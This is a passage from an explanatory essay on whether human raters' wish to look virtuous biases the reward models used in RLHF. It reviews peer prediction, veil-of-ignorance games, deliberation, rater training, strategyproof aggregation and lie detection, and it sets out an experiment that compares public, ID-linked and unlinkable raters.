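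The truth serum is one of a family of methods called peer prediction, which score people by comparing their answers with other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI systems. It calls the classic assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs unrealistic, and proves that a large and diverse group can make up for disagreement. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantees concern average scores, so honesty may no longer be the best strategy if a company pays a bonus only to raters above some threshold. They designed a method for two-option questions that avoids this problem.

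A cruder scheme that pays raters for agreeing with each other would make the distortion worse, since they would all try to guess the most popular answer. Even the truth serum can correct only deliberate misreports. It gives a self-deceived rater no reason to doubt her answer, and a few cents may not persuade a rater who worries about looking heartless to record her real opinion.

### A veil of ignorance and a discussion

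The philosopher John Rawls suggested that people choose rules for society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to AI in 2023. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people played a game in which a group harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones. Participants chose whether the assistant should maximize the group's total harvest or help the worst-off players first.

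Participants who didn't know which field they would get chose more often to help the worst-off. They also talked more about fairness when explaining their choice and were more likely to stick with it after they learned their position and had a selfish reason to change. Their attitudes to risk and their politics didn't adequately explain the result.

The veil of ignorance removes self-interest but not the motive to signal. Participants knew researchers would see their choices, and helping the worst-off also looks generous. The veil might still help a rater who condemns strangers more harshly than she would condemn herself. A developer could ask her how a chatbot should speak to a plagiarist if she might be the plagiarist, the cheated author or a classmate. This could reduce some self-deception, because she can't tailor her answer to excuse herself.

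Structured deliberation lets people hear objections, which ordinary raters never do. But it also gives them an audience, so they may compete to sound principled or stay quiet to avoid a fight. Organizers can limit this by collecting written views before the discussion and holding a secret vote afterward.

Some AI projects keep participants apart. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, but participants could not reply to each other. A model Anthropic trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own principles. In a 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people in small groups write down their opinions on divisive questions. An AI drafted a group statement, members criticized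 it in writing, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Neither project tested whether people were more candid than they would have been face to face. Deliberation also takes far too long to use for every pair of answers.

### Training and paying raters

Developers could also teach people how to rate. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple computer game in which a vehicle earns points by collecting coins and reaching a goal. People compared pairs of short routes. An algorithm might assume raters prefer the route that has earned more points so far, or the one that shows better decisions. The researchers taught some raters to use the first standard and others the second.

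Training made raters' choices fit the intended standard better in a study with ten people per group. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, only the points standard carried over, perhaps because judging the quality of decisions was too tiring. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. An algorithm that learned from people trained on the points standard performed comparatively poorly, so following the standard more closely didn't guarantee a better result.

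Raters could similarly practice separating "Which answer would help this user more?" from "Which answer would I rather be seen choosing?" This might help them notice an internalized concern, and even some self-deception. But the researchers could check what their training had done because the game had known rules and a correct score. A company that trains raters to ignore their moral discomfort can't easily tell whether it has removed signaling or taught them to agree with the company.

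Bonuses mostly address low effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a scheme that pays raters based on how consistent they are with themselves. In its model, a rater either judges a pair carefully or picks at random, and pay that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold. But a careful rater who always picks the more respectable answer would earn full pay, since consistency checks can't detect a constant bias.

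Other schemes try to stop raters from manipulating the chatbot. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who exaggerate their preferences to get the chatbot they want. Suppose five raters privately want bluntness levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the developer uses the average, the rater who wants 5 can raise the result from 3 to 5 by claiming to want 15. If the developer uses the median, the result stays at 3. The paper proposes a more elaborate method based on medians, which leaves raters little to gain from lying if the data cover enough different situations.

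Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that completely removes raters' incentive to lie can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) instead describes charges that would make truthful reporting the best strategy for raters, although it notes that most existing RLHF systems don't use them.

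All these schemes assume that a rater cares about what the chatbot will do. Someone who is signaling cares about how her choice makes her look, and she may not care what the chatbot learns. The median also doesn't protect against a shared bias. If all five raters claim to want 2 points less bluntness than they really want, the median falls by 2.

### Learning what a lie looks like

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behavior alone can't reveal a person's values, has suggested signs of lying as another source of evidence. In *Using lying to detect human values*, he notes that people can often tell from a grimace or a pause when someone is pretending to hold values they don't. He thinks this happens because people have a mental model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts, so lying about them produces the same signs as lying about anything else.

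Armstrong therefore proposes training an AI to detect lies about facts, where researchers can check the truth, and then applying it to moral statements. For example, the AI could learn from a woman's statement that she forgives her brother, but discount it if she sounded the way people do when they lie about where they were last night. He acknowledges that this assumes lying about values resembles lying about facts.

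Existing research gives the assumption only weak support. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people distinguish lies from truths only about 54% of the time, so the signs can't be very obvious. Software may do better. In 2009, Rada Mihalcea and Carlo Strapparava had people write sincere and false statements about abortion, the death penalty and their best friend. A program could tell them apart about 70% of the time when trained on the same topic, but only about 60% when trained on the other two. Going from factual to moral statements is probably a bigger change than switching among these topics. The participants also lied because researchers had asked them to, and those lies may look different from lies told to protect one's reputation.

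Even a fairly good detector of insincerity would make many mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 moral statements are insincere, and the detector correctly classifies 70% of each kind. It would flag 140 insincere statements and 240 sincere ones, so if a developer discarded everything it flagged, most of the discarded statements would be sincere.

A commenter on Armstrong's post made the more basic objection that people who claim values they don't live by usually believe what they say. The detector could catch deliberate misreports but not self-deception, because a self-deceived rater isn't lying. It would also need a recording of the rater's voice or face, or at least a written explanation, because a click alone doesn't show whether she is lying. If she knew about the recording, she would have to worry about how she came across in it.

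### Measuring the effect of an audience

Developers may not need to remove the audience if they can measure its effect. They could randomly assign raters to more public or more private conditions and give the reward model an extra input that marks the condition. The model would learn how scores change with visibility. When training the chatbot, developers could set this input to "private" for questions about a patient's prognosis and "public" for questions about discrimination.

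Splitting raters into conditions that differ in privacy lets researchers record an influence on the ratings that would otherwise go unseen. It works for deliberate misreports, but it can't show how much pressure remains in the private condition. It also makes each condition's estimate less precise.

Before building such a system, a developer should find out whether the effect exists. The experiment proposed earlier, which compares named raters with untraceable ones, could include a third group known only by an ID number. For the same pay, 1,500 raters would compare the same pairs of answers, with 500 randomly assigned to each of three conditions:

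- **Public:** a panel really will see each rater's name next to her choices, and she knows this.
- **ID-linked:** the company sees her choices next to an ID number, as on most rating platforms.
- **Unlinkable:** the form asks for no ID or personal details, and everyone receives the same payment code, so the company can't connect a set of choices with a person.

Each rater would judge 30 pairs of answers to moral questions and 10 pairs on subjects such as recipes or tax forms. Beforehand, a separate group would say which answer in each moral pair makes the person who chooses it look better. If each rater's choices are only slightly correlated with one another (0.05), this design would measure the difference between two conditions to within about 2 percentage points.

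The researchers would have to distinguish candor from carelessness. Suppose 62% of public raters choose the better-looking answer. If a fifth of the raters whose answers can't be linked to them click at random and the rest choose as the public raters do, the share falls to about 60%, which looks like a small reduction in signaling. The solution is to include pairs where the better-looking answer is unpopular. If 38% of public raters choose it, random clicking would raise the share to about 40%, while greater candor would lower it. A few pairs with one obviously wrong answer would also show how much attention each group was paying.

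The researchers would then train one reward model on each condition's data. Two reward models can differ by chance, so they should also split each condition's raters randomly in half, train a model on each half's data, and measure how much the two disagree. To make the comparison fair, they would train the models for the three conditions on samples of the same size. Finally, they would use the models to score pairs of answers that no rater had seen.

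| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Raters favor better-looking answers more as visibility rises, and the reward models do too on new pairs | Reward models inherit signaling |
| Raters shift, but the reward models differ no more than the random halves do | Signaling exists, but training on this much data doesn't pass it on |
| Raters choose alike in all three conditions | Visibility doesn't matter here, or raters didn't believe the promise of privacy |
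| Choices shift as much for recipes and tax forms as for moral questions | Visibility changes effort or style, not moral signaling in particular |
| Raters shift in opposite directions that cancel out | Different raters have different audiences in mind |

The first result would be the strongest evidence for inheritance, especially if the reward models differed most on pairs where one answer looks much better than the other. If chatbots trained with the three reward models still behaved alike, the constraint on training would have kept the bias out of them.

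If most raters said afterward that they had believed the promise of privacy, the third result would count against the idea that they knowingly misreport their views, but not against internalized concerns or self-deception.

The ID-linked condition matters most in practice because it resembles how raters work now. If its reward model closely matched the unlinkable one, developers would gain little from stronger anonymity. If it matched the public one, replacing names with numbers would give raters almost no protection.
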